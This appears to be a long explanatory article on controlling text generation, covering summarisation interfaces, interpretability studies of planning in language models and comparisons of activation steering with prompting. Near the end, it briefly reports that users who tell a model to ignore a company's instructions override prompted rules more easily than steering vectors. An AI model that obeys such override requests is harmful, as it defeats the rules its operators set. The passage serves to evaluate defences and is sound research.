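Suppose the summariser can copy one of three words, with weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the selector gives them probabilities of 0.6, 0.05 and 0.4. A threshold of 0.15 excludes the second word. In a simplified version of the calculation, the program then rescales the other two weights to 0.71 and 0.29. In the Merkel article, the selector blocked the husband's name and profession, and the new summary said only that Merkel and her husband were on their Easter trip.

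On news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, the selector raised the summaries' ROUGE-L score from 36.1 to 38.3, even without a user choosing the content. ROUGE resembles BLEU but mainly rewards a summary for including the wording of the human one. Three ways of training content selection and writing together scored between 35.5 and 35.8, and the researchers concluded that content selection "cannot be easily solved with a single model". But joint and separate training gave almost the same results on the basketball reports, so the lower scores here may reflect the difficulty of training with a mask more than a general rule.

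Training the selector separately also makes it easy to adapt. Gehrmann reports that a summariser trained on CNN and Daily Mail articles scored 20.6 on New York Times articles. Adding a selector trained on 1,000 New York Times sentences raised the score to 25.3, and one trained on 100,000 raised it to 27.7. A summariser trained on New York Times articles reached 39.7, so a new selector can't replace full training.

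The selector finds a little over 60% of the words that the human summaries copied, and only slightly more than half of the words it marks are correct. A writer might therefore want to change many of its decisions.

### Forward and backward through an article about Mars

Gehrmann and colleagues built an interface in 2019 that lets the user control these decisions. In their approach, which they call collaborative semantic inference, the user and the model take turns making decisions that the user can understand. The interface shows the article on the left and the summary on the right.

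In forward inference, the system takes the article and the user's selection and writes new sentences. Selected text has a blue background. If the user deselects a sentence, the system sets the selection probability of all its words to zero, so the summariser can't copy them. In backward inference, the system estimates which words in the article a finished summary covers and underlines them in red. If the user edits the summary, the underlining changes to match.

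The researchers illustrate the interface with Anna, the imaginary journalist from Gehrmann's dissertation, who is summarising an article about water on Mars. She first selects the whole article and asks for three sentences. The red underlining shows that two of them come from a single long passage about ancient oceans and reservoirs. She thinks this is the right topic but wants more detail, so she clicks a button that reduces her blue selection to the words underlined in red and asks for another sentence.

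The new sentence describes how Mars lost its water over billions of years. Anna doesn't like it and deletes it. Backward inference shows which sentence in the article most influenced the deleted one, so she deselects that source sentence and tries again. This time the summariser writes about the water trapped in the planet's polar ice caps, and she keeps the result.

Later, Anna notices that a sentence about the depth of the ancient ocean is not underlined in red. She selects it and asks for one more sentence. The summariser writes that the ocean was about a mile deep at most and adds "nasa scientists say". That phrase already appears elsewhere in the summary, so she deletes it by hand. The underlining updates again, and she can check how much of the article her six sentences cover.

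This comes close to the control that Anna lacked with an ordinary summariser. She can see which content the system used, reject part of it and get a new sentence without losing the earlier ones. She also controls the order of topics, even though the system has no setting for it, because she adds one sentence at a time and can change the selection before each one.

### What the copying switch leaves open

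The switch works well partly because the summariser copies nearly all its words from the article. With the content selector, only 0.5% of the words in its summaries did not appear in the article, compared with 14.8% in human summaries. Blocking a passage therefore removes most ways of mentioning it. A model that paraphrases freely could still report the blocked passage in different words. The 2019 summariser can do this too, since its encoder still reads the whole article, but it seldom does.

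Anna might also misunderstand the switch. When she deselects a sentence, she probably means "leave this fact out", but the program only stops the summariser from copying those particular words. If another sentence in the article states the same fact, the summariser can copy it from there. Selecting a sentence doesn't guarantee that it will appear either, unless Anna deselects almost everything else. This choice is much clearer than state 50, but its meaning still differs slightly from what a writer is likely to want.

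A separate network produces the red underlining by comparing each word in the article with the words in the summary and estimating whether the summary used it. This lets it analyse sentences that Anna wrote herself. Gehrmann and colleagues describe this backward inference as a way to see which decisions would have led to a given summary, but the underlining shows how well the summary matches the article, not necessarily how the summariser came to write it. That is enough for checking coverage. To find out why the summariser made a mistake, Anna would need evidence from the summariser itself. The interface offers some in its grey bands, which show where the summariser's attention went.

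Selecting the right content also doesn't make the sentence true or sensible. In the researchers' story, Anna types "The water is" and asks the system to finish the sentence. It writes that the water "is very likely wet for a longer period of time" than scientists had thought. Anna accepts this and corrects only the tense. A real editor would presumably object to the claim itself, and no change to the selection would explain or fix the error.

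### The cost of adding a choice

A built-in choice takes extra work to design and train. The first version of backward inference was accurate by the usual measures, but the researchers found its underlining unhelpful in the interface and had to develop a better model before the results matched what people expected. Designers also have to build each choice for a particular task, so a switch for copying news articles would help little in a system that writes stories.

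Gehrmann and colleagues kept to one type of choice partly because more would make training harder. They also thought that more might lower the quality of the text and overwhelm users, though they did not test how many choices would be too many. With only one type of choice, Anna can't set the tone or choose between one long sentence and two short ones, except by rewriting the text herself.

The training data also limited the controls, because users could request output that the model had never learned to produce well. When people asked for long summaries, the text was often repetitive or ungrammatical, which the researchers traced to training examples that rarely contained summaries of more than three sentences. They changed the interface to start with a short summary and add sentences one by one. This gave people better text and more control over the content, but it didn't teach the model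 to write a long summary in one go.

The user also has to read the article, judge the suggestions and change the selection. Gehrmann and colleagues accept that their approach doesn't suit jobs such as summarising thousands of documents without supervision. It makes more sense for a journalist who is responsible for every sentence anyway.

### What people want from a summariser

Gehrmann and colleagues did not run a controlled user study. They used internal tests, described as pilot studies in Gehrmann's dissertation, to improve the design. For example, testers preferred to see the blue and red markings in one view instead of switching between several. The story about Anna shows what the interface can do, but she is fictional, so it can't show that real journalists would work faster or write better summaries. The researchers left that evaluation to future work.

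A later system, *SummHelper* (Slobodkin, Nachum and colleagues, 2023), provides some evidence from real users. It also asks the user to choose content before it writes. The program suggests about 30% of the article's sentences, and the user can accept or reject them and highlight other passages. A language model then turns the highlighted text into a summary, which the user can edit while the program shows which source passages match each summary sentence.

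Six people acting as intern journalists summarised one news article with SummHelper and another by editing a standard model's summary. They strongly preferred SummHelper for controlling the content and making sure nothing was missing. Their ratings on these questions averaged 4.7, on a scale where 1 favoured plain editing and 5 favoured SummHelper. Using SummHelper took longer, 11.1 minutes compared with 7.0 for plain editing.

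The extra time seems to have gone into careful reading. With plain editing, participants usually skimmed the article and accepted the summary with few changes. With SummHelper, they considered each suggestion and often kept only part of it. Being asked to choose the content may have made them think harder about it. But the study had only six participants, the two tools used different language models, and nobody compared the quality of the finished summaries. In a separate test, six other users rated the generated text 4.7 out of 5 for covering their highlights and 4.2 for sticking to those highlights, so it sometimes added content they had not chosen.

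In *Mapping the Design Space of Human-AI Interaction in Text Summarization* (2022), Cheng, Smith-Renner and colleagues compared a wider range of designs. They reviewed 70 papers, identified five ways for people to work with a text generator and built a mock-up of each, writing the summaries and suggestions themselves instead of using a working model. They then interviewed 16 people with experience of editing or summarising.

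| Way of working | What people liked | What worried them |
|---|---|---|
| Highlight source text and set the length and style | Choosing what matters without having to write | They couldn't edit the final summary |
| Pick one of several summaries | Very little effort | All of them might be poor |
| Edit a finished summary | Freedom to change anything | Editing could take as long as writing |
| Edit while the system updates the rest | Trying out different versions | A small edit could change everything else |
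| Write with suggestions from the system | Control over the final text | Suggestions could interrupt their thinking |

Most participants wanted to be able to edit the final text, whichever design they were using. How much control they wanted beyond that depended on the task. Some were happy to hand over most of the work for a Reddit post but wanted to be more involved with a government bill. Several wanted to know why the system had included particular information. One person hesitated to change a summary much because it felt like going against the AI.

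The worry about small edits is a demand for fine-grained control. One participant feared that rewriting the first sentence would make changes "ripple" through the others. Gehrmann and colleagues' interface largely avoids this because it keeps the existing sentences when it adds a new one. It also lets people highlight the source, edit the final text and decide when to ask for suggestions, which covers much of what Cheng and colleagues' participants wanted. But those participants were reacting to perfect behaviour that the researchers had prepared in advance. They might have felt differently about a real system that ignored a highlight or stated the obvious.

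Newer tools have kept parts of this design. *Traceable Text* (2024) links phrases in a summary to the passages they summarise, which gives readers some of the same information as the red underlining. Highlighting has also become a common way to direct language models, but systems often process it differently. According to *Interaction-Augmented Instruction* (2025), current tools can combine a user's clicks and highlights with the written prompt into a single instruction for the model.

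The two kinds of highlighting could look identical to Anna. In the 2019 interface, deselecting a passage prevents the summariser from copying from it. In a tool that turns the highlights into an instruction, the same click instructs the model to leave the passage out. A capable language model will often do so, and it may be better than the copying switch at removing the fact itself, which is what she wants. But the model can still use any part of the passage, so she has to read the new summary to check whether it did.

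## Rhyming verse: plans held inside language models

Anna's copying switch exists because its designers put it there, but nobody put a planning stage into Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model from Anthropic. Anthropic's researchers looked for signs of planning in the model's rhyming verse. They gave it the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," and it added "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". According to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), the researchers expected to find no planning, because they had guessed that the model wrote word by word and picked a rhyme only at the end of the line.

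Verse makes this guess easy to test. The first line fixes the sound that the second must end with, several words before the model has to produce the rhyme. If the model already represents "rabbit" before the second line begins, that representation probably isn't there just to help produce the next word, "His".

### How researchers found "rabbit"

A language model has thousands of activations for every word in each of its layers. A single one usually plays a part in many unrelated concepts, so reading them one by one tells a researcher very little. Researchers therefore train a second network, called a transcoder, to imitate one step of the model's computation with a much longer list of numbers, most of them zero:

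*z* = *f*(*Eh* + *b*)  *h*′ = *Dz* + *c*

Here *h* is the list of numbers that enters the step, and *h*′ is the transcoder's estimate of the step's output. The transcoder learns *E*, *b*, *D* and *c* during training, and *f* typically turns negative numbers into zeros. Each entry in *z* is a feature. To work out what a feature stands for, researchers look at the texts that activate it most strongly and the words it directly makes more likely. If both relate to rabbits, they label it "rabbit".

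To alter a feature, they change its value in *z* to get a new list *z*′, then add *D*(*z*′ − *z*) to the model's own result at that step. The model then continues writing from the altered result. Lowering the value suppresses the feature, and raising it injects the concept.

Using a transcoder with 30 million features, Anthropic's researchers traced the word "rabbit" back through the features that contributed to it, to the line break after "grab it", where features for both "rabbit" and "habit" were active. When they suppressed "rabbit" at that point, the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit". When they injected "green", it wrote a sensible line that ended in "green" and no longer rhymed. The same kind of change at any other position had no effect.

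The middle of the line changed as well as the ending. "Like a starving" leads naturally to an animal, and "a powerful" to "habit". In a further test on 25 poems, the model ended its line with the injected word 70% of the time. So this network contained an intermediate decision that nobody had designed, and researchers could read it, change it and usually get matching text.

However, the plan looks more like a weighted blend of options than a hard choice of the kind in John's two-line list. "Rabbit" and "habit" were active together, and suppressing one let the other take over. The researchers also found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, either because the transcoder missed some or because the model doesn't always plan. Understanding a prompt of a few dozen words took a few hours of human effort.

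### Predicting a word and causing it

Researchers had already shown that a probe, a small program trained to predict a model's later words from its earlier activations, is often right. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, argue that this is not enough to show planning. A model that always writes 0, 2, 4, 6 would be perfectly predictable without planning anything, and a probe can pick up information that the model never uses.

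One standard for showing that a language model plans requires two kinds of causal evidence. Forward planning means that something in the model's activations causes a specific word or concept to appear later. Backward planning means that it also causes the model to write earlier words that prepare for that word or concept. If a model holds "Austin" in its activations while reading "The capital of Texas", and later writes "is Austin", that could be forward planning. It is backward planning only if "Austin" also helped to produce "is", which is unlikely, since the model would write "is" whatever the capital was.

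Hanna and Ameisen show that a probe can predict a model's later word from activations that have little causal effect on it. They asked models to continue a story with a sentence that introduced a new animal. For some models, including Llama 3 8B, a probe could predict the animal fairly well before the sentence began. The researchers then used activation patching, replacing the activations at the end of the prompt with those from the end of another prompt that had led to a different animal. The model switched to that animal in fewer than 10% of cases, and usually it kept the original one. The model may have stored its choice in several places, but the sentences gave little sign of planning, since an opening like "A small, curious" could introduce almost any animal.

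### Tests on open models

Outside researchers couldn't repeat Anthropic's experiment on Claude because neither the model nor the transcoder was public. They studied open models instead.

Gemma 2 2B, a Google model with about two billion parameters, completed the carrot couplet with "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) checked whether it had planned that ending. They counted a feature as planning only if it promoted a specific later word and if subtracting it early on changed the next word, changed at least one word in between and removed the later word from the text. No feature met both conditions. The features for "habit" made a difference only at the last word, so the model seems to have improvised.

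The same model did meet the conditions in some short programming tasks. Of 60 tasks it solved, the researchers classed 13 as planning and 11 as improvisation, and gave the rest neither label. In one task, the program had to sort pairs by their second item. A feature for the "1" in the upcoming sorting rule was already active when the model wrote the comma after the list's name. When the researchers suppressed that feature, the model closed the bracket instead, and the program failed its test.

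In another task, an earlier version of the model, without instruction tuning, wrote a wrong formula. It had features for both a correct and an incorrect continuation, and suppressing the incorrect one produced the right formula. A developer could make a similar repair in a pipeline. But the conditions don't establish backward planning in Hanna and Ameisen's sense, because they require only that the words in between change, not that those words suit the planned word. Subtracting a feature could also change the program for some other reason, although the researchers excluded nonsensical results.

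In *What's the Plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) used a simpler method on 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They averaged a model's activations at the end of 85 lines with one rhyme, did the same for another rhyme, and took the difference. They multiplied this difference by 1.5 and added it to the activations at a single position while the model wrote a new couplet. When they added it at the last word of the first line, the new rhyme appeared about as often as the models normally rhymed, except in a few weak models. After a first line that ended in "wing", one model originally wrote "Soaring above where true joy will sing". Steered towards "-ight", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

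To test for backward planning, Maar and colleagues removed the last word of each second line, hid the first line and had the model fill the gap. Every model produced words with the right rhyme more often than chance. After steering, the models produced words with the new rhyme at a similar rate. The researchers concluded that this kind of planning is universal and occurs even in models with one billion parameters. Shared subject matter might explain part of the effect, since lines that end in "night" are often about darkness, which makes "light" a likely word anyway.

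Hanna and Ameisen reached a more cautious conclusion with five Qwen3 models of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. At the end of the first line, they turned down the features for the original rhyme and turned up those for a different one. The larger models switched to the new rhyme up to about 40% of the time, whereas the largest normally rhymed about 60% of the time.

They also measured how soon the altered line diverged from the original. Random sampling makes lines diverge too, so they compared the two effects. The intervention changed the intermediate words more than sampling did in the models with 8 and 14 billion parameters, but not in those with 0.6 and 1.7 billion.

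However, the altered wording may not prepare for the new rhyme any better than the original wording. The researchers removed the last word from each original and altered line and had the model complete the lines while they were still steering it towards the new rhyme. It produced that rhyme about equally often from both. This conflicts with the result of Maar and colleagues, although the continued steering could have hidden a small contribution from the wording. Hanna and Ameisen traced the features and found that the larger models typically retrieved the rhyme sound from the first line only near the end of the second.

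### Where the rhyme is stored

Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, compared probes with patching in Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 models of up to 70 billion parameters. Their probes could predict the rhyme from the line break, and did so better in larger models. They then took pairs of first lines that differed only in their last word, such as "fright" and "fear", and copied activations from one run into the other. The table shows how often the completion switched to the other line's rhyme when they copied the activations from every layer at one position.

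| Model | Copied at the last word of line one | Copied at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B | 76% | 1% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 85% | 67% |
| Llama 3 8B | 79% | 0% |
| Llama 3 70B | 75% | 2% |

Only Gemma 3 27B relied substantially on the information at the line break. In the other models, a probe could often find the rhyme there, but changing it made almost no difference. Ma and Rui traced most of the effect in Gemma to five attention heads, the units that carry information from one word to another. They used only five pairs of lines, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but a steering check on many more lines showed the same pattern.

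A few months later, Jacopin (2026) tested four small open models in *Planning or Improvisation?*. He injected the word "around" at the line break in Gemma 2 2B, and it became the first word of the next line in 703 of 720 attempts. The rhyme hardly changed. A typical result was "Around the beach he soon found out", which still ends in the expected rhyme. When he instead replaced all the activations at the line break with those from a poem with another rhyme, the new rhyme appeared in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without intervention. This difference is small enough to be chance.

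*What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* reported finding Anthropic's planning site in two of these models. Jacopin corrected the paper in July 2026 because the intervention had worked at the position immediately before the rhyme word, not at the line break. An intervention there can produce the next word directly, without a plan. He doesn't think his negative results refute Anthropic's, since Claude is much larger and he had to find features by a different method.

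### How common is planning?

The studies differ more in their conclusions than in their results. Maar and colleagues call planning universal, but they too found a strong effect at the line break only in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B. Their claim about all 23 models depends mostly on changing activations at the last word of the first line. That word supplies the rhyme sound, so changing them is rather like changing the input. Any model that rhymes has to use that sound, but it can do so without having already chosen how the second line will end.

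Planning a sound also differs from planning a word. When the first line ends in "grab it", it determines what the next line should rhyme with, but the model can still choose between "rabbit" and "habit". Maar and colleagues, Ma and Rui, and Hanna and Ameisen mainly changed the sound in their couplet experiments. Anthropic's experiment is better evidence of a decision because the researchers changed the word and the model wrote a line that suited the new one.

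Size clearly affects planning, but it isn't the only factor. Hanna and Ameisen found more planning in larger Qwen3 models, yet Llama 3 70B did not use the line break, while the much smaller Gemma 3 27B did. Maar and colleagues also measured stronger effects in instruction-tuned models than in their base versions. Nobody has yet explained why Gemma 3 27B differs from the other models.

### A plan that a person can read as text

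Labelling features takes expertise. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) instead trained one copy of a model to describe a list of activations in words and another to reconstruct the activations from that description. The closer the reconstruction was to the original activations, the higher the description scored.

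They applied this to the carrot couplet on a newer and more capable model, Claude Opus 4.6. At the line break, the description repeatedly mentioned "rabbit". The researchers replaced "rabbit" with "mouse", "habit" with "house" and "carrot" with "cheese" in the description. They converted the original and edited descriptions back into activations, took the difference and added it to the model's activations at the line break. One result was "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse".

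This comes close to editing a written plan but is much less reliable. The intervention worked about half the time, and "house" came up roughly as often as "mouse". Some completions were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". The description of the couplet also mentioned "wearing my white jacket", which appeared nowhere in the prompt. Someone who edits one phrase in such a description might therefore be changing something that was never part of the plan. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) advises readers to look for recurring themes and not to trust single claims.

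### What a writer can do with a hidden plan

Gehrmann's statement that deep learning models take no discrete decisions along a reasoning chain now looks too strong. End-to-end training sometimes leaves intermediate decisions in a form that people can't read without special tools. But his argument was about control, and the experiments support it. Changing the planned rhyme from "rabbit" to "habit" requires access to the model's activations, which a journalist using Claude in a chat window doesn't have.

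Open models remove that barrier, and Anthropic has released code and a public demonstration of its text descriptions for several of them. But a writer would still have to find the right position, layer and strength for every intervention. In Jacopin's tests, the best strength varied by a factor of 25 between combinations of model and transcoder. In one of them, choosing a different feature for the same rhyme changed the resulting probability from 3.5 times its starting value to more than 33,000 times.

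A writer who wants the couplet to end in "habit" can ask for it in the prompt. With a current model, this will usually be quicker and more reliable than changing the activations. But prompting doesn't show the writer that the model was about to write "rabbit", or that "habit" was the other candidate. In a pipeline, the user can see the candidates and choose between them in the same list. Researchers can see and change the model's hidden plan to some extent, but not in a way that a writer could use for everyday editing.

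### From rhymes to content and structure

The evidence outside verse is strongest for plans that reach only a word or two ahead. A model that completes "Someone who handles financial records is" needs to anticipate "accountant" to choose "an" instead of "a". Among the five Qwen3 models that Hanna and Ameisen examined in detail, only the largest chose "an" reliably. Suppressing its features for "accountant" made "an" less likely. Strengthening such features made "an" more likely in models that had chosen wrongly, including those with 4 and 8 billion parameters. Maar and colleagues got a similar effect in all 23 of their models by steering answers between nouns such as "eye" and "heart". However, Hanna and Ameisen could do little to change the choice between the Spanish articles "el" and "la", mainly because they found few features for the coming noun.

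Longer preparation is rarer in prose. Hanna and Ameisen also injected features for particular words into the openings of children's stories. One continuation changed from "She saw a cat and started to follow it" to "She saw a cat in the night", where "in the" prepares for "night". But even in the largest model, only about 10% of the outputs contained the intended word, led up to it with suitable wording and made sense. On general text, Ma and Rui's probes predicted a word eight places ahead no better than a guess based on word frequency.

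Paragraphs are closer to the choices that matter to Anna. In *ParaScopes*, Pochinkov, Volkova and colleagues (2025) tried to recover the next paragraph from Llama 3.2 3B's activations at the break before it. In one method, they inserted the activations into a copy of the model with an otherwise blank prompt and had it generate text. In the other, they trained a simple mapping from the activations to a numerical summary of the paragraph, which a separate program turned into text. They scored the results by their similarity to the real paragraph, with 1 as a perfect match.

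| What the paragraph came from | Similarity to the real paragraph |
|---|---|
| A blank prompt | 0.20 |
| Activations placed in a blank copy of the model | 0.43 |
| The first five tokens (words or parts of words) of the real paragraph | 0.50 |
| Activations translated by the trained mapping | 0.55 |
| The full preceding text | 0.82 |

The activations therefore revealed about as much as five tokens of the paragraph would. They indicated the general subject well but the details poorly. When the researchers tried to recover an outline of a whole document from the activations just before the model began to write, 54% of the outlines matched the real one at least moderately on subject, but only 24% shared even minimal details with it.

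These experiments mostly test prediction. The activations can make a blank copy of the model write about a subject, but that doesn't show how much the original model relies on them when it also has the whole prompt and the text so far. None of the experiments tested for a decision about the order of facts, such as whether John's employer comes before his birthplace, or changed one to see whether the document changed to match. The models were also small, and larger ones may plan further ahead.

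Pochinkov and colleagues tested when the subject of a second paragraph becomes readable inside Gemma 2 9B, using 20 pairs of topics. Text recovered from positions before the paragraph break had an average similarity of 0.12 to the second topic, compared with 0.48 at the break itself. The method may miss plans that the model stores in some other form, but these results suggest that an editor who wanted to change the subject of the second paragraph would find almost no sign of it until the model had finished the first.

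## Controlling style by prompt and by activation steering, at three levels of detail

Changing a text's tone depends less on finding the model's hidden plan than changing its subject does, because qualities such as enthusiasm and formality run through the whole text rather than being settled at one point. A developer with an open model can use activation steering, which shifts the model's activations towards the desired tone at every word. A writer with only a chat window can ask for the tone in a prompt. Researchers have compared the two methods on the same targets, from a general tone down to a single word.

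### Adding a direction to the activations

The simplest steering method is difference in means, or DiffMean. A researcher collects some texts that have the wanted style and some that don't, runs them all through the model and records the activations at one layer. The steering vector *w* is the average for the first group minus the average for the second:

*w* = mean(*h*⁺) − mean(*h*⁻)

While the model writes, a program adds this vector to the activations *h* at each word, multiplied by a strength *α*:

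*h*′ = *h* + *αw*

Suppose the layer had only two activations, which averaged 0.8 and 0.3 in enthusiastic texts and 0.2 and 0.1 in flat ones. The vector would be the difference between these averages, (0.6, 0.2). At a strength of 2, the program would add 1.2 to the first activation and 0.4 to the second. Maar and colleagues changed rhymes with the same kind of difference, but they added it at a single position.

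Researchers can set the strength of steering to any number, while in a prompt they can only use words such as "slightly" or "very". They can name the steering vector because they chose the texts used to compute it, but they can't tell from it which tone the model was about to use, or why.

### From enthusiasm to "hooray"

*How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measures how precise this kind of control can be. Its test, SteerEval, has 72 targets in three domains: sentiment, personality and language features. Each domain has three levels of detail. Level 1 specifies what to express, such as high enthusiasm. Level 2 adds how to express it, here with celebratory emphasis. Level 3 requires an exact marker, the word "hooray".

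A language model wrote the targets, test questions and pairs of example answers, and people checked them. The two answers in a pair differ as little as possible, so that the target accounts for most of the difference.

The researchers tested Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1, three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Another model, GPT-4.1 mini, gave each answer three scores from 0 to 4, for expressing the target, following the instruction and reading fluently. The combined score is the harmonic mean of the three, which is 3 divided by the sum of 1/score. An answer with scores of 4, 4 and 1 gets a 2, although its ordinary average is 3.

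They compared prompting with three kinds of steering vector: DiffMean, PCA, and RePS. PCA takes the direction in which the activations of the positive examples vary most, while RePS learns its vector through training. For each vector, they searched for the best steering strength on a separate set of questions.

On Gemma, the combined score for PCA fell from 1.67 at level 1 to 0.05 at level 3, DiffMean fell from 2.76 to 0.07, and RePS fell from 2.94 to 1.72. Prompting stayed near 3.0. The table below averages the scores Xu and colleagues list for the three domains. For Gemma, these averages are slightly higher than the ones they quote, but the pattern is the same.

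| Method | Gemma, level 1 | Gemma, level 2 | Gemma, level 3 | Qwen, level 3 | Llama, level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 1.19 | 1.18 | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.07 |
| Prompt | 2.96 | 3.21 | 3.12 | 3.11 | 2.72 |
| Prompt with three examples | 3.02 | 3.22 | 3.12 | 3.27 | 3.21 |
| PCA | 1.78 | 1.49 | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.13 |
| DiffMean | 3.00 | 2.85 | 0.09 | 0.14 | 0.16 |
| RePS | 3.02 | 2.72 | 1.92 | 1.01 | 1.00 |

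DiffMean steering matched prompting on general targets, but on exact markers it did hardly better than the unsteered model. Because this decline is particular to activation steering, control over these models doesn't have to weaken as the target becomes more specific.

The way researchers compute the vectors probably explains much of it. If two answers differ only in the word "hooray", most of their activations are similar, so the average difference is small and noisy. The program then adds the same vector at every word, although "hooray" needs to appear only once, in a suitable place. RePS holds up better, perhaps because its training directly rewards answers that contain the marker. Increasing the steering strength made the answers worse, and the marker was often still missing. A prompt contains the word itself, so the model can copy it.

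Prompting was far from perfect, though. When prompted for exact sentiment markers without examples, Gemma averaged only 2.57 out of 4 for expressing the target. Adding three examples lowered the average to 2.37. A judge assigned these ratings, so they don't show how often the marker appeared, which a simple word search could have counted. SteerEval also tests only one target at a time, in a single exchange.

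### Better vectors and better labels

Prompting had already scored highest in a broader comparison. In *AXBENCH*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) tested 500 concepts for each of four layers in two Gemma 2 models, with 2 and 9 billion parameters. They used a similar combined score, but on a scale from 0 to 2. Prompting averaged 0.894, the best fine-tuning method 0.741 and DiffMean 0.239. Sparse autoencoders, which many researchers had hoped would make steering practical, averaged 0.165.

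A sparse autoencoder resembles the transcoder that Anthropic used to find "rabbit", but it learns to rebuild the model's activations instead of imitating a step of the model's computation. Researchers label its features with concepts in much the same way and steer the model by turning a feature up or down.

The concepts in AxBench came from an existing list of labels for such features, so each concept had a feature that supposedly matched it. But a language model had written the labels, and Wu and colleagues thought that poor labels might partly explain the low score.

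Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, tested this by labelling features differently. They recorded which features were active in posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, and matched them with the tags users gave the posts, such as "baseball". Features from several of the sites steered the larger Gemma 2 model about as well as LoRA, a common fine-tuning method. The rest of the title claims that sparse autoencoders can outperform simple baselines, which is fair if the baseline is DiffMean's published score, but prompting still worked better.

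They also discarded features with little effect on the output, then kept only the 50 best matches between features and labels. Their experiment shows that some features steer well, which helps researchers who want to know what a feature does. A writer instead starts with a style and needs a feature for it, and there may not be one.

Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*, tried to improve the vector instead. Their method, RePS, uses pairs of answers to the same instruction, one with the concept and one without. It trains the vector so that adding it to the activations makes the answer with the concept more likely than the other, and removing its direction from them favours the answer without the concept.

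On the smallest Gemma model, the RePS vector scored higher than prompting at one layer (0.756 to 0.698) and lower at another (0.606 to 0.731). On models with 9 billion parameters or more, prompting won every comparison. At 27 billion, it scored 1.547 and the vector 1.269. Better training of the vectors narrowed the gap considerably, but larger models also follow instructions better, which raises the score that steering has to beat.

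### What steering damages

Fine-grained control also means leaving the rest of the text unchanged. AxBench and SteerEval measure this only through their scores for fluency and instruction following. In *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) looked for a wider range of side effects. They tested 23 methods on the same two Gemma 2 models and also measured knowledge, mathematics, social bias, truthfulness and refusal of harmful requests.

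The next table shows some of their results for the smaller model, with all changes measured on scales from 0 to 2. A-PSR, one of the newest methods, applies learned directions at every layer and adjusts their strength from word to word.

| Method | Gain in expressing the target | Loss of relevance to the instruction | Loss of fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| RePS | 0.92 | 0.48 | 0.17 |
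| DiffMean | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.26 |
| A-PSR | 1.31 | 0.48 | 0.07 |

RePS expressed the target about as well as prompting but did more than four times as much damage to relevance. A-PSR had a stronger effect than prompting but also did damage. When Yang and colleagues weighted eleven side effects equally and combined them, any activation method that beat prompting on the target also did more damage overall, on both models. Turning up the strength generally increased both the effect and the damage. With instructions in Chinese, Korean, Italian or Spanish, the loss of relevance rose to 0.82 for RePS but only to 0.20 for prompting.

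Jørgensen and Hansen call feature steering "controlled damage" and consider it less useful in production for that reason. Steering does change the style, but increasing enthusiasm, for example, may also make the answer stray from the question.

Steering has one clear advantage over prompting, which is that it works better when a user tells the model to ignore a company's instructions, such as a ban on certain content. Wu and colleagues tested this with 20 rules and scored how well the model followed them while still writing a fluent and relevant answer. On the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3, a prompt placed before the user's message scored 0.275 out of 2, while a RePS vector used in reverse scored 0.734.

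The same prompt had scored 0.774 on the smallest model. As models became better at following instructions, they also became more likely to obey a user who told them to ignore earlier ones. The user cannot edit a steering vector, so it isn't overridden in this way. Without such an attack, prompts were still better than steering vectors at keeping out unwanted content.

### Asking for a degree of formality

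Since steering rarely beats prompting, the case against Gehrmann's view depends mainly on how well prompts work. Most tests check only whether a property is present, but *GenCtrl* (Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can produce a requested amount of it. Models wrote a story with a requested formality, such as 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, and a separate program scored the result. If the score missed the target, the next message told the model whether the story was too formal or too informal and gave the requested and measured scores.

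They distinguish controllability from calibration. A model is controllable over the whole scale if, for every level of formality, some request can produce it, whatever the earlier conversation was about. It is calibrated if a request for 0.3 produces a story that scores 0.3. With a fully controllable but badly calibrated model, a person could get any level but would have to find out which number to ask for.

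To estimate what a model can reach, the researchers send it requests drawn at random from the scale and record the scores that come back. Apart from a minimum of one sample per level, the number they need is

*m* ≥ log(*δ*/*N*) / log(1 − *p*)

Here *N* is the number of levels, *p* is the smallest probability at which a level still counts as reachable, and *δ* is the accepted risk of missing a reachable level. For ten levels, with *p* and *δ* both at 0.05, this gives 104 samples. If a level never appears in these samples, the researchers can be 95% confident that random requests produce it less than 5% of the time. They repeat the process after different conversation openings and keep only the levels reached after every opening.

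None of the three small models tested could reach the whole scale from a plain request, even after five turns. With five examples in the first prompt, Qwen3 4B and Gemma 3 4B reached it by the fifth turn, but SmolLM3 3B did not. Qwen3 was the best calibrated, with a median error of 0.09. Feedback often made the models overshoot, even though it gave them the exact size of the error.

Among Qwen models from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, the larger ones could cover more of the formality scale, but calibration improved little beyond 4 billion. Without examples, the 14-billion-parameter model still missed the requested value by about 0.25 on average, compared with 0.33 for choosing a formality at random.

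This looks very bad for prompting, but the request is strange because the model isn't told what 0.3 means to the scoring program. Human writers would probably miss the target too. Examples show the model the scale, which may be why they helped Qwen3 and Gemma 3 more than feedback did. When Cheng and colleagues asked for strings of one to ten characters, where the number has an obvious meaning, Gemma 3 4B was almost perfectly calibrated. An editor is more likely to paste in a letter and ask for the same degree of formality than to request 0.3.

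### When every requirement has to hold

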